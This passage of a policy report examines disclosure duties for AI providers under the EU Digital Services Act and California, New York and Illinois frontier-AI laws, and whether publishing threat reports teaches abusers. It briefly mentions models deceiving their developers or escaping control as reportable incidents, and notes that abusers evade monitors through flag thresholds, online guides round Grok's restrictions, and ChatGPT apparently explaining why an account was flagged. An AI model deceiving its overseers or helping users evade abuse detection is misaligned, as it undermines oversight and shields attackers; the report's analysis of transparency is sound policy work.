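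Sources differ on when this begins. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives the end of December, which is effectively the same date. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which doesn't fit a four-month period.

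The public will wait longer to see OpenAI's first risk assessment. The first companies that the Commission designated, in April 2023, had to assess their risks that August but published the assessments only in November 2024, after their first audits. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would become public in about spring 2028.

Researchers may get information sooner. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study the risks that the Act covers or to assess OpenAI's measures against them. They could ask for the detection rates and return rates that no company publishes, although a request for users' conversations would raise privacy problems. Other researchers have a right only to data that is already public on the service, which is of little use for studying private chats.

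The vetting procedure has started slowly. PPC Land (2026) reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them. The procedure had been open for only about two months by then, so this is weak evidence of how it will work for ChatGPT, which Ireland's regulator will handle. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment two years after designating it.

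### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

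New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes a 2026 amendment that replaced the original definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. AI Law Wiki gives the new threshold as $500 million, the same as California's.

Both laws require developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", but New York gives them less time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) compare the rules:

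| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die | 72 hours |
| What the developer must report | Incidents that have definitely happened | Also incidents it reasonably believes have happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

An incident report in New York can be short. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, it contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so victims can't sue under it.

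Ordinary misuse almost never counts as a critical safety incident in California. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

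The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and wounded about 25, which is below the threshold in California's law, and a shooting planned with a chatbot isn't on the law's list anyway. Grok's millions of sexualised images wouldn't qualify either, nor would the Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, unless the damage was enormous. According to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the final New York law shares some of California's key definitions, so it would probably treat these cases in much the same way.

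Even when an incident qualifies, the public may learn little about it. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. That summary could list no incidents however much fraud, harassment and hacking had occurred. Partnership on AI objects more generally that recent laws and voluntary commitments favour private disclosure.

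Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could check claims that outsiders have to take on trust. But if the audits cover only the catastrophic risks in a developer's framework, they will reveal little about the misuse that fills most threat reports.

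### Whether disclosure teaches abusers

A threat report that explained exactly how a provider linked 29 accounts would help the next operator avoid having their accounts linked, and someone who knows that a provider investigates after three flags can stop at two. Publishing totals and rates carries almost none of this risk, because nobody can evade a monitor by knowing how many accounts it caught last year.

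There is little evidence on how large the danger is. No published study appears to have measured whether a technique becomes more common after a threat report describes it, although providers could check this in their own logs. Wan and colleagues considered a similar worry about disclosing how companies protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies described these protections publicly, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe that disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all. Their judgement is about general descriptions and wouldn't justify publishing a classifier's thresholds.

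Abusers can also learn about safeguards in other ways. A ban shows them that something gave them away, and guides to getting around Grok's restrictions are available online. Van Rootselaar reportedly learned from ChatGPT why OpenAI had flagged her first account. If providers stayed silent, they would therefore keep information from defenders more reliably than from determined attackers.

Providers usually close the accounts involved before they publish a case, and they share some of the more sensitive findings privately. The Digital Services Act lets a designated company remove material from its public reports if publication would weaken the service's security or harm users. The company must still send the full version to the regulators, with its reasons for each removal. Canada's Bill C-34 would likewise keep some details out of the public version of a safety plan. Only someone who has read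 the full version can tell whether a company wants to hide a detail because it would help attackers or because it is embarrassing.
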